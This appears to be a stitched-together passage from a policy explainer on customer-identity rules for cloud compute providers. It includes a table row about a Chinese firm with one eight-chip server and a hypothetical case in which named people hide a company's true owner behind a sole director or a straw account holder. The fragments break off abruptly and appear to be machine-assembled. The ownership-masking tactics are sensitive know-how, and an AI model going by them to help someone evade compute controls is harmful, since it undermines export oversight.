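| A Chinese company with one eight-chip server | The company's details and verified identity, and the same for its beneficial owners | The parent's headquarters; no licence for this server alone, but it counts towards the threshold |

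Under the proposal, Ravi's 15-minute signup might have taken days, unless the provider let him start with a limited account. He would also have had to ask Mei Tan, whom he may never have met, for her personal details.

The proposal would at least have made the provider ask about Harrow Lane's ownership. Joanne could still have named herself without obviously lying, because she was the company's only director and so arguably had substantial control. The foreign shareholder would then have been the only clue to the man.

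If Joanne had opened the account in her own name, even that clue would have been missing. The customer would have been a real person in Leeds with her own card and passport, and the provider could have fully complied with the proposal by verifying her.
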